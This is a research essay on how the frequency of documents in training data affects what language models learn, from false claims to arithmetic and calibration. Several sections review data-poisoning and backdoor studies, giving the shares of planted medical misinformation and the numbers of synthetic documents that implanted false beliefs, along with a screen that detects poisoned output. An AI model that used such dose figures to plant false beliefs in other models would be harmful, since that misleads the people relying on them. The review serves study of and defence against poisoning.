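A hoax shows the same weakness outside the laboratory. Researchers published papers about an invented disease, "bixonimania", and Futurism reports that Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity treated it as real. The papers mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, which should have given them away. But all three chatbots can search the web, so the case doesn't show whether any model had learned the claim in training.

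### When the signs mislead

Most of the positive evidence comes from artificial data in which the source is much easier to identify than on the web. Joshi and colleagues named the agent at the start of every line, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same two strings throughout. Real sources are less uniform. A newspaper prints corrections and horoscopes, and a forum may contain the only accurate account of an obscure software fault. *Formality is Favored* includes no experiment that changes the sources in pretraining, so its explanation of where the original models' preference for newspapers came from remains a hypothesis.

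A model may also identify a persona without using it consistently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports a test in which the prompt contained about a hundred individually unremarkable facts about Hitler, but not his name. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time. But on questions that required combining that identity with other knowledge, such as who his doctor was, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next.

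## Do planted false claims behave like planted triggers?

A planted claim is a false statement that somebody deliberately adds to training data. On the exposure view, a few hundred documents should be enough to make a model assert a planted claim, just as 250 were enough to install a backdoor. On the balance view, the number depends on the competing text, so a claim about an obscure enzyme might need a few dozen documents and a claim about vaccines many thousands.

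Researchers have tested planted claims in two settings. Some trained models from scratch on ordinary text with a small amount of false text mixed in. Others took a finished model and trained it further on a small dataset full of the false claim. The second approach concentrates the false text at the end of training, when text has the most influence on what the model retains, so a number of documents that is enough to plant a claim there may not be enough in pretraining.

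### Vaccine misinformation in pretraining

The best-known pretraining study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which The Pile mentions more than 14 million times. For ten topics in each field, they used GPT-3.5 to write 5,000 false articles per topic in the style of research papers, and they kept the other topics as controls.

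The team first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained on clean data. In the other six, false articles about one field replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The 50,000 articles about a field averaged 600 tokens each, or about 30 million tokens in total, but even the lower dose used 157 million. Each article must therefore have appeared about five times on average, or ten times at the higher dose. A run of this length covers roughly a tenth of The Pile, which would include about 23,000 genuine mentions of an average topic, compared with at least 26,000 appearances of false articles about it. Genuine mentions vary widely by topic, and depression appears in The Pile far more often than most drugs do, but for many of the attacked topics the false articles weren't rare.

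According to TechSpot, these models also produced more harmful text about medical topics that the team hadn't attacked. Neither the balance view nor the exposure view predicts this, because both concern only the documents on a particular question. The models may have learned to continue medical text in general as if its writer were unreliable, an explanation closer to the source view.

The more relevant result for rare claims comes from larger models, with 4 billion parameters, which the team trained on 104.7 billion tokens that included misinformation about vaccines. The smallest share of misinformation that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001% of tokens. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This must mean percentage points,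 or about one more harmful passage in every twenty, since reviewers read only hundreds of passages and could not have detected a 4.8% relative change in a low rate.

The reviewers judged continuations of short openings rather than answers to questions. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists ten openings for the vaccine experiments, and half are about risks, side effects or dangers. The clean model received the same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the increase might be smaller for more neutral openings.

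The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including three sets of medical questions and two medical sections of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is not very surprising because few exam questions touch on any particular planted claim, and models this small may score too close to guessing for a modest loss of knowledge to show.

### Share or count?

A million tokens is also the lowest dose at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect from their gibberish trigger, and Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000. Roughly the same amount of text therefore seems to work for a trigger and for false claims about a heavily discussed subject. This supports the exposure view only weakly, because the effects differ greatly in size. The gibberish trigger visibly degraded the models' output, while the vaccine articles changed about one passage in twenty.

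Like the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter models all trained on the same amount of text, so the result can't show whether the share of false articles matters or their number. Alber and colleagues assume the share matters when they estimate what a similar attack on a larger model would take. LLaMA 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as the smaller models, so they estimate that the attack would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000. If the exposure view is right, about 2,000 might still be enough. The balance view also gives 40,000, provided the larger corpus has the same mixture, because it would contain twenty times as much genuine text about vaccines.

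These articles are also hard to compare with a trigger because every poisoned document in a backdoor experiment teaches the same response, while 2,000 articles about vaccines can make many different false claims. Reviewers counted any harmful statement, so a claim they counted could have appeared in far fewer than 2,000 articles. The study is good evidence that a small amount of medical misinformation makes a model's text somewhat worse, but it doesn't establish how many documents it takes to change the answer to one question.

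Ordinary web text may already contain some false claims at a comparable rate. By the rough estimate given earlier, documents that support a link between vaccines and autism make up about 0.002% of Dolma.

### Checking the output instead

Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied a relevant abstract from the medical database PubMed with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. The team acknowledges that the first two were weak tests, because the models had never learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents.

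They had more success with a screen that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. GPT-4 breaks a passage into statements of the form "drug, treats, disease". A second program matches each statement's concepts and relationship to the closest ones in the graph, which records 416,302 statements. The screen flags the passage if any statement has no counterpart there. A separate step handles negation, so that the screen doesn't mistake "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" for the false claim that it does.

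The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and that the screen also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only one passage in twenty were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 12 of every 13 warnings would be false alarms. An advantage of the screen is that it doesn't depend on how the model came to make the false statement. But it also flags true statements that are missing from the graph, so it is likely to wrongly flag new or specialised findings.

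### Thousands of documents in a finished model

*Believe It or Not* gives a clearer document count for individual claims, but only for further training. The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents mentioned earlier comes from comparing runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents.

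That threshold is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that installed a backdoor. The gap is smaller in tokens. The documents containing the false claims averaged about 500 tokens, so the threshold is 1 to 5 million tokens, or roughly 2 to 12 times the combined length of the 250 poisoned documents. The comparison is loose because one study implanted claims in an already trained 70-billion-parameter model and the other trained smaller models from scratch.

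How many documents a claim needed depended on how plausible it was. The researchers sorted the claims into four groups:

| Kind of false claim | Example | How readily the model adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Often found it plausible even before training |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Strong adoption by 10,000 documents |
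| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Strong adoption by 10,000 documents |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Still increasing at 40,000 documents |

They also looked for a way to predict success before training. The original model's ratings of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a poor predictor. The probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions was much better, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

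The balance view offers a natural explanation for this. The probability a model assigns to a false answer before the new training partly reflects how strongly its pretraining text favoured the true one, so a claim with more text against it should take more documents to implant. But a claim can be implausible even if few documents directly contradict it. Hardly anyone has written that New York is not in the Himalayas, yet a claim that it is would conflict with much of what a model has learned about the city. A support ratio that counts only documents for and against the claim would not capture how this conflict makes the claim harder to implant.

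Repetition could partly replace variety. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set for the same number of training steps. For one egregious claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered adoption from 80% to 50%. Variety mattered more when the model had to use a claim indirectly, for example when writing software for an oven after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Paraphrases of a single description worked nearly as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on tasks like this.

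### Does the model hold on to the claim?

To test whether models that repeat a planted claim would abandon it when challenged, the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The models mostly kept to the false answer, except on some of the egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Models that had received the claim only in their prompt gave it up much more often. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

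The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal activity to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the planted claims. Except when the claims were egregious, it usually labelled the planted claim true and the real fact false. This alone is weak evidence that the models had come to treat the claims as knowledge, because the classifier made the same error with claims supplied in the prompt, which the models readily gave up under pressure.

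A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a classifier on 59 of these and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The classifier identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So the most plausible claims looked like ordinary knowledge inside the network, at least to a linear classifier, while the others were detectable. But the classifier may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, since they used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text does.

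### True and false statements in the same dataset

*Believe It or Not* added false documents without adding any that contradicted them. Churina and colleagues mixed false passages with correct ones. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 questions, such as which animal runs fastest. For each question, some passages gave the right answer (the cheetah) and the rest all gave the same wrong answer (the tiger). They varied the share of false passages from 10% to 100%.

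Between roughly 25% and 35% of the models' answers matched neither option. Leaving those out gives the last column below.

| False share of the passages | Answers giving the false option | False share of the clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to 64% | at least 73% |

The paper's abstract says that poisoning of 50–100% flips more than 55% of responses, but this is true only of the two highest levels. The clear answers follow the proportions in the new training text fairly closely, as the balance view predicts. But the exposure view also predicts an increase in false answers, because the total number of passages stayed the same and a higher false share therefore meant more false passages. With about 900 passages per question, going from 10% to 50% false raised the number of false passages from about 90 to about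 450.

Other results don't fit either view well. The models' preferences often flipped suddenly after long periods with little change. They changed more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, the opposite of what would happen if heavy coverage in pretraining protected a fact. When models trained only on false passages, their preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or fewer than 80 passages per question. But the models also lost much of their commonsense reasoning, and late in training they often justified their false answers with repetitive loops or fragments. The final percentages may therefore reflect general damage as well as the learning of particular claims.

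Tian and Rizoiu kept the number of statements naming each country's real capital fixed at 465 and added 500 or 1,000 naming a false one. With 500, the false statements made up 52% of the total, and two small Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, they made up 68%, and the models favoured the false capital in nearly every direct test. A model that matched frequencies would behave much like this, since its preferred answer should change when false statements make up about 50% of the total.

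The size of the preferences supports the same conclusion. In the smaller model, the true capital had led by 16 to 18 units of log-probability per token. After training with 500 false statements, the two capitals were within 0.3 of each other on average. If the model had matched frequencies exactly, the difference would have been ln(500/465), or 0.07. What the model had learned about these capitals in pretraining had almost no remaining influence. In this setting, the competing text that mattered was in the latest dataset. It is therefore risky to infer from further training how a claim would fare in pretraining, where true and false documents are mixed from the start.

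The false capitals also had little effect on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities as the capital. For models trained on 1,000 false statements, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. The training data used just five sentence templates, so the result fits the finding in *Believe It or Not* that a model must be trained on varied documents about a claim before it applies the claim widely.

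A second experiment used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.76% of a small dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

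A hundred passages is close to the number expected under the exposure view, although 500 longer documents had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The bushfire model was far smaller and had probably seen little about these police figures before. Planted claims in further training have no single threshold comparable to the 250 documents for a trigger.

### A sweep that measured something else

An experiment on Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence of such a threshold than it first appears. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the model on 40 false facts with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each. They report that the "belief rate" rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, but their table gives 0.08 for the original model and 0.21 for one document per fact. The increase from 1 document to 500 was therefore much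 smaller than the text suggests.

More importantly, these rates come from tests on 80 false facts that weren't among the 40 in the training data. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would accept any statement placed between special tags in its prompt, so they supplied each of the 80 facts in the prompt and counted the answers that relied on it without mentioning where it came from. The sweep therefore shows how well the model learned to accept tagged statements in general, not how many documents it takes to plant one claim in its weights.

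For that habit, the variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a larger sweep with 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions was 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. To plant individual claims for comparison, the researchers trained a separate model for each claim on 10,000 documents, the upper end of the range in *Believe It or Not*.

### The experiment that would settle it

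None of these studies varied the false documents and the competing documents independently while training a model from scratch. A suitable experiment could use invented people and substances, so that no other text in the corpus would favour either answer. For each question, some documents would give an answer that the researchers had designated true, and others a conflicting one, in the same range of styles. Let F be the number of false documents on a question, T the number of true ones and N the size of the corpus. The results could then be fitted with

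ln(odds of the false answer) = a + b ln F − c ln T − d ln N

In the simplest form of the balance view, the model matches frequencies, so the odds are F/T, b and c are both 1, and d is 0. On a pure exposure view, rebuttals and unrelated text make no difference, so b is positive and c and d are 0. If the odds depend only on the false claim's share of the corpus, b and d are equal and c is 0. A mixture is quite possible. For example, the ratio might matter only once F has passed some minimum. Questions with no true documents would reveal that minimum, but the formula doesn't cover them.

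One training run could test many combinations. With five values each for F and T, from 30 to 3,000, and 40 questions for every pair, the experiment would need 1,000 questions and about 1.8 million documents. At 500 tokens each, the documents would make up less than 1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Researchers would then repeat the run with several model sizes on the same corpus, and with one model size on corpora of different sizes, because the main backdoor experiments mostly increased model size and corpus size together. A separate set of real but little-known facts could test the effect of plausibility, and asking the questions again after post-training would show which claims survived it.

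*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) comes closest to this design. It reports experiments in which models of four sizes were trained on corpora with different amounts of poisoned text added and no clean documents removed. The poison was either gibberish or text that switched from English to French, so nothing in the corpus rebutted it. The models' sensitivity to the poison depended on both their size and how far training had progressed. An experiment on false claims would therefore have to test each model at several points during training, because a difference in timing could look like a difference in the number of documents needed if the models were compared only at the end.

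## Do models calculate, or repeat frequent numbers?

A model can learn a planted claim about vaccines or a false capital only from text that states it, but a model that can calculate doesn't need to have seen the answer to a sum. Under both the balance and exposure views, predictions are based on counts of the documents on a particular question. Those predictions should therefore be accurate for sums if the model recalls the answers, and inaccurate if it works them out.

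### Why a procedure should protect a model

Suppose one web page states that 317 × 482 = 152,784 and no other page in the corpus mentions this product. The correct answer is 152,794. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so any particular one is probably rare. If a model stored products in a table, the false answer would have a support ratio of 100%, and the model would repeat it if one exposure were enough to store it.

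A model that multiplies digit by digit uses a method it learned from all the other multiplications in its training text. The correct ones counteract a false product, even though none of them multiplies the same two numbers. One wrong product, or even a few hundred scattered ones, should barely affect the model's answer.

This protection has limits. Du and colleagues found that a model can learn to add and still memorise wrong sums, and Krestnikov's models learned false procedures about as readily as true ones.

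### Accuracy on common and rare numbers

In 2022, the evidence seemed to point towards something closer to a table. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model trained on The Pile. They counted how often each whole number appears in The Pile, then had the model add and multiply, with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They summarised the effect of frequency as a performance gap:

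gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

They also tested conversions between units of time, for which they counted how often the number appeared within a few words of the unit.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Mean accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
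| Years to months | 8 | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0.0 |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in The Pile, so the model had many chances to learn them. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to reason shouldn't do much worse on less common numbers, and that people should check a model's performance against its training data before crediting it with reasoning.

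### Are common numbers simply easier?

The multiplication test had 5,000 problems and 50 possible second numbers, so there were about 100 first numbers and only about ten in each tenth by frequency. The ten most common numbers in English text are probably mostly single digits, and multiplying by 2 or 10 takes fewer steps than multiplying by 87. Ni (2026) also writes in a survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, that small integers and round numbers dominate training text. GPT-J could therefore have shown a large gap even if frequency had no effect of its own.

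More recent tests confirm that difficulty matters. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications and found that accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. Multiplying 40 by 22 requires no carrying, while multiplying 99 by 55 requires it in three columns. Round numbers such as 40 are both more common in text and less likely to need a carry.

The size of the numbers doesn't explain everything, because GPT-J did more than 20 points better on 24 than on 23. But 24 may also be easier to work with, since it has small factors and 23 is prime. A better test would compare problems of similar difficulty. For example, 1,987 × 6 and 3,987 × 6 need almost the same steps, but 1,987 looks like a recent year and is probably much more common in text. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the gap, and they recommend changing the training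 data to test whether it did.

The gap of zero between common and rare numbers for decades and years is also of limited use, because a model that gets 99.6% right makes almost no errors to compare between them. The result does show that a model can apply a very simple rule, putting a zero on the end, to nearly every number in the test.

Newer models have reached that level on ordinary addition. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested models on every sum of two positive numbers below 500, about 249,000 sums, without any worked examples. OLMo 2 got 22% wrong with 1 billion parameters but only 0.05% with 32 billion. Llama 3 8B got 0.24% wrong, so even if all its mistakes fell in the rarest tenth of the sums, it would still get 97.6% of those right. The remaining errors don't closely follow rarity. The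 team could not correctly decode four numbers from the smallest Llama 3 model's representations, and two of them, 0 and 4, are extremely common.

### Neither a table nor the school method

High accuracy doesn't show how a model gets its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models, including GPT-J, as they completed short sums. They found the neurons that most affected the answer by replacing neurons' activity with activity from a different sum and checking how the answer changed.

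Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. When Llama 3 8B completed "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron made every answer between 150 and 180 more likely, because it was active for any subtraction with a result in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns, and their combined effect favoured 158. The team could match 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. They call this combination a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a table of memorised sums nor the method children learn at school.

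Bolton and colleagues found errors consistent with this account. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, that digit was still odd or even to match the correct one 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model had evidently worked out the rough size of the answer and whether the tens digit was even, but not the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models, which were much less accurate, showed no such pattern in their tens digits.

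A model learns each heuristic from many different sums, so one false sum in the training text should have little effect on it. But if the text contains few sums of a certain kind, the heuristics for them may be less reliable. Accuracy could then depend on how often that kind of sum appears, even in a model that stores no answers.

### Small digits in wrong answers

Frequency can also affect individual digits. Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number in many real-world datasets is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that digits in the corpus used for OLMo 2 followed this law closely.

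They then assembled seven sets of problems, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences, in which every digit was equally common in the correct answers. All six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, compared with 10% in the correct answers. The skew was stronger at the first incorrect digit of wrong answers, so digit frequencies seem to matter most once a calculation has gone wrong.

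Some of that skew could arise without influence from the training text. Products of varied numbers tend to follow Benford's law, so a model that multiplies the wrong numbers will often get an answer that starts with 1.

Shao and colleagues attribute the preference for frequent digits to a small set of neurons in the network's last layers, within the feed-forward blocks that process each position in the text separately. They scored how strongly every neuron favoured each digit, and the combined scores had a correlation of 0.949 with digit frequencies in the corpus. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only ten digits. As a more direct test, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1 whenever a model was about to write a digit. One model had solved 366k = 5856 as k = 161, but correctly gave 16 with those neurons off.

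On simple equations, switching off these neurons corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Switching off other neurons might also correct some answers and spoil others. The experiment supports a link between these neurons and some errors, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that showing the corpus caused the bias would require changing the training data.

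### Which country is larger?

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data. They studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by recalling both areas and comparing them, or by choosing the country it has read about more often. OLMo 2's corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times, but Brazil is 15 times larger.

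The team trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences stating correct comparisons. Throughout training, they measured how well three things predicted a model's choices: how often each country had appeared, its position in the question and the true values. At first the models favoured the more frequent name. Later they favoured either the first name or the last. They started to choose correctly only after that, and only if they had enough examples.

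| Comparisons as a share of the text | When the model began to choose correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 0.01% (about 110,000 tokens) | never |
| 0.1% (about 1.1 million tokens) | after about 2,500 training steps |
| 1% (about 11 million tokens) | within 1,000 steps |

The experiment used a fixed total amount of text, so it can't separate the effect of the number of comparisons from the effect of their share of the corpus. It does show that a model can need a minimum amount of text to learn a method, just as it can to learn a fact.

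When the researchers made all countries about equally frequent, the early preference for frequent names was much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. This is causal evidence that word frequencies produce the preference, although evening them out also meant selecting different documents, which may have changed the training text in other ways. With natural frequencies, the preference never entirely disappeared, and even late in training the models did better when the correct country was the more frequent one.

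Larger models trained on ordinary text went through similar stages. The OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries' areas. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. In the earliest saved copy of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine types that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer.

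A finished model may choose the wrong answer even when it knows the relevant numbers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for quantities such as river lengths, then asked them to compare pairs of items. The models would have been right more often if they had followed the numbers they had given. On questions balanced so that popularity didn't predict the answer, they were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular. The order of the two names usually affected their choices more than popularity did. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

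However, popularity doesn't always mislead models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that asked them to choose between two scientists. The wrongScientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45–57% of the questions the models got wrong. If anything, the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was more famous.

### Documents that teach a method

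In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on particular model answers. The answers came from two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, which were each given 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have taken too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate how much the log-probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

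For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain the low mathematical figures, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in documents that had not ranked highly.

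Instead, the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to every question that needed the same method. One task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or computer code for this calculation for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

If these estimates are right, a page that gives the wrong slope formula could slightly affect a model's answers to thousands of problems, while a page that gives the wrong slope for one problem would hardly affect any. A support ratio for a mathematical question should therefore count the documents that teach the right or wrong method, which a search for the answer would miss.

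The main weakness is that 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, are a small sample of the pretraining data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the exact answers, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also chose types of problem the models usually got right, so the results may not apply to problems where a model has no reliable method.

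### Arithmetic in late 2026

Very long sums rule out recall almost completely, because hardly any pair of random 50-digit numbers has appeared in print. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had leading models of 2025 add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but most mistakes were slips in a procedure. The models misaligned the numbers or mishandled a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. These slips accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

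The carrying errors looked largely random. If a model slips with probability p at each borderline column, its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the results roughly followed this formula. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits numbers into groups of three digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few errors when it could run a short program to add the numbers.

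Even when a model calculates, its procedure can depend on a familiar format. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), one model got 81.6% of sums right when it wrote the result normally. On a separate set of sums, it got 22.7% right when it had to write the digits from right to left. The school method of addition also works from right to left, so a model using that method should not be so much less accurate in this format.

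Newer models make far fewer mistakes. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including one that multiplied two nine-digit numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on many kinds of elementary tasks. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a task. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved understanding images.

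Models have improved even faster at advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest part of that benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. In September, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Nobody had written a proof before, so no model could have copied it from its training text.

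### Numbers a model has to remember

No calculation can produce the year a bridge opened or the number of people in a town. A model has to recall such numbers, so the rest of its training text gives it much less protection against false ones. It could reject a river length of 90,000 km, which is more than twice the distance around the Earth, but it can't work out that a river is 621 km long rather than 612.

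Mistakes with such numbers are common. In *FactNet* (2026), 28% of models' wrong answers to factual questions substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave an incorrect value in the right units. Frequency still affects recall in fairly recent models. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. Those scores cover all kinds of facts, not only numbers.

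*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) appears to show the opposite, but it counted mentions of medical concepts rather than of the numbers models had to recall. It tested whether models could give the numeric codes for concepts in a standard clinical vocabulary, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency in hospital discharge notes and the rate of invented codes. Doctors write "asthma" rather than its code, so a concept's frequency in their notes is a poor guide to how often a model has seen the code. To measure a model's exposure to a number it recalls, we need to count the documents that give the number together with the thing it describes.

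Many answers combine recall with calculation. To give a town's population density, a model may recall the population and the area, then divide the first by the second. If it learned a wrong population from one page, correct division will still produce a false density that no document states.

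## Does a model's confidence show how thin the evidence was?

A user who gets a false population density from a model can't tell that the model learned it from one inaccurate page. If models were less confident in claims they had learned from only a few documents, users could check the low-confidence answers and trust the rest. Whether that works depends on how the user measures confidence and why the answer is false.

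### Probabilities, repeated samples and words

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives an answer, the agreement among several answers it samples, or a statement such as "I am 80% sure". Calibration can differ between these measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong.

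Token probabilities are hard to use as a measure of confidence on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable after post-training or when models reasoned step by step before answering.

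Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability on those questions would reduce the loss, so pretraining should make this simple correction. But the model can adjust the probability only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably reach, and it can't do this when it reasons step by step. The team proved part of this account and supports the rest with weaker theorems and the experiments.

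### How true but rare facts lead to false answers

A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved this for ideal training data, in which each document contains at most one claim and every claim is true. They also assume that the documents are independent samples from a fixed source and that the model generates text without a prompt. The claims are arbitrary, so a model can't infer one from the others, and every claim not seen in training is equally likely to be true.

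A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a monofact. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. This is a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a fact that none of the earlier ones did. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others probably haven't turned up yet.

With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's generated claims that are false satisfies

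hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims / false claims) − 7/√n

Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration by grouping claims to which the model gives similar probabilities and finding the average frequency of each group's claims in real text. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between these averages and the model's own probabilities. The third term compares the number of true claims with the number of plausible false ones and is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. The last term allows for an unlucky sample of documents and shrinks as the corpus grows.

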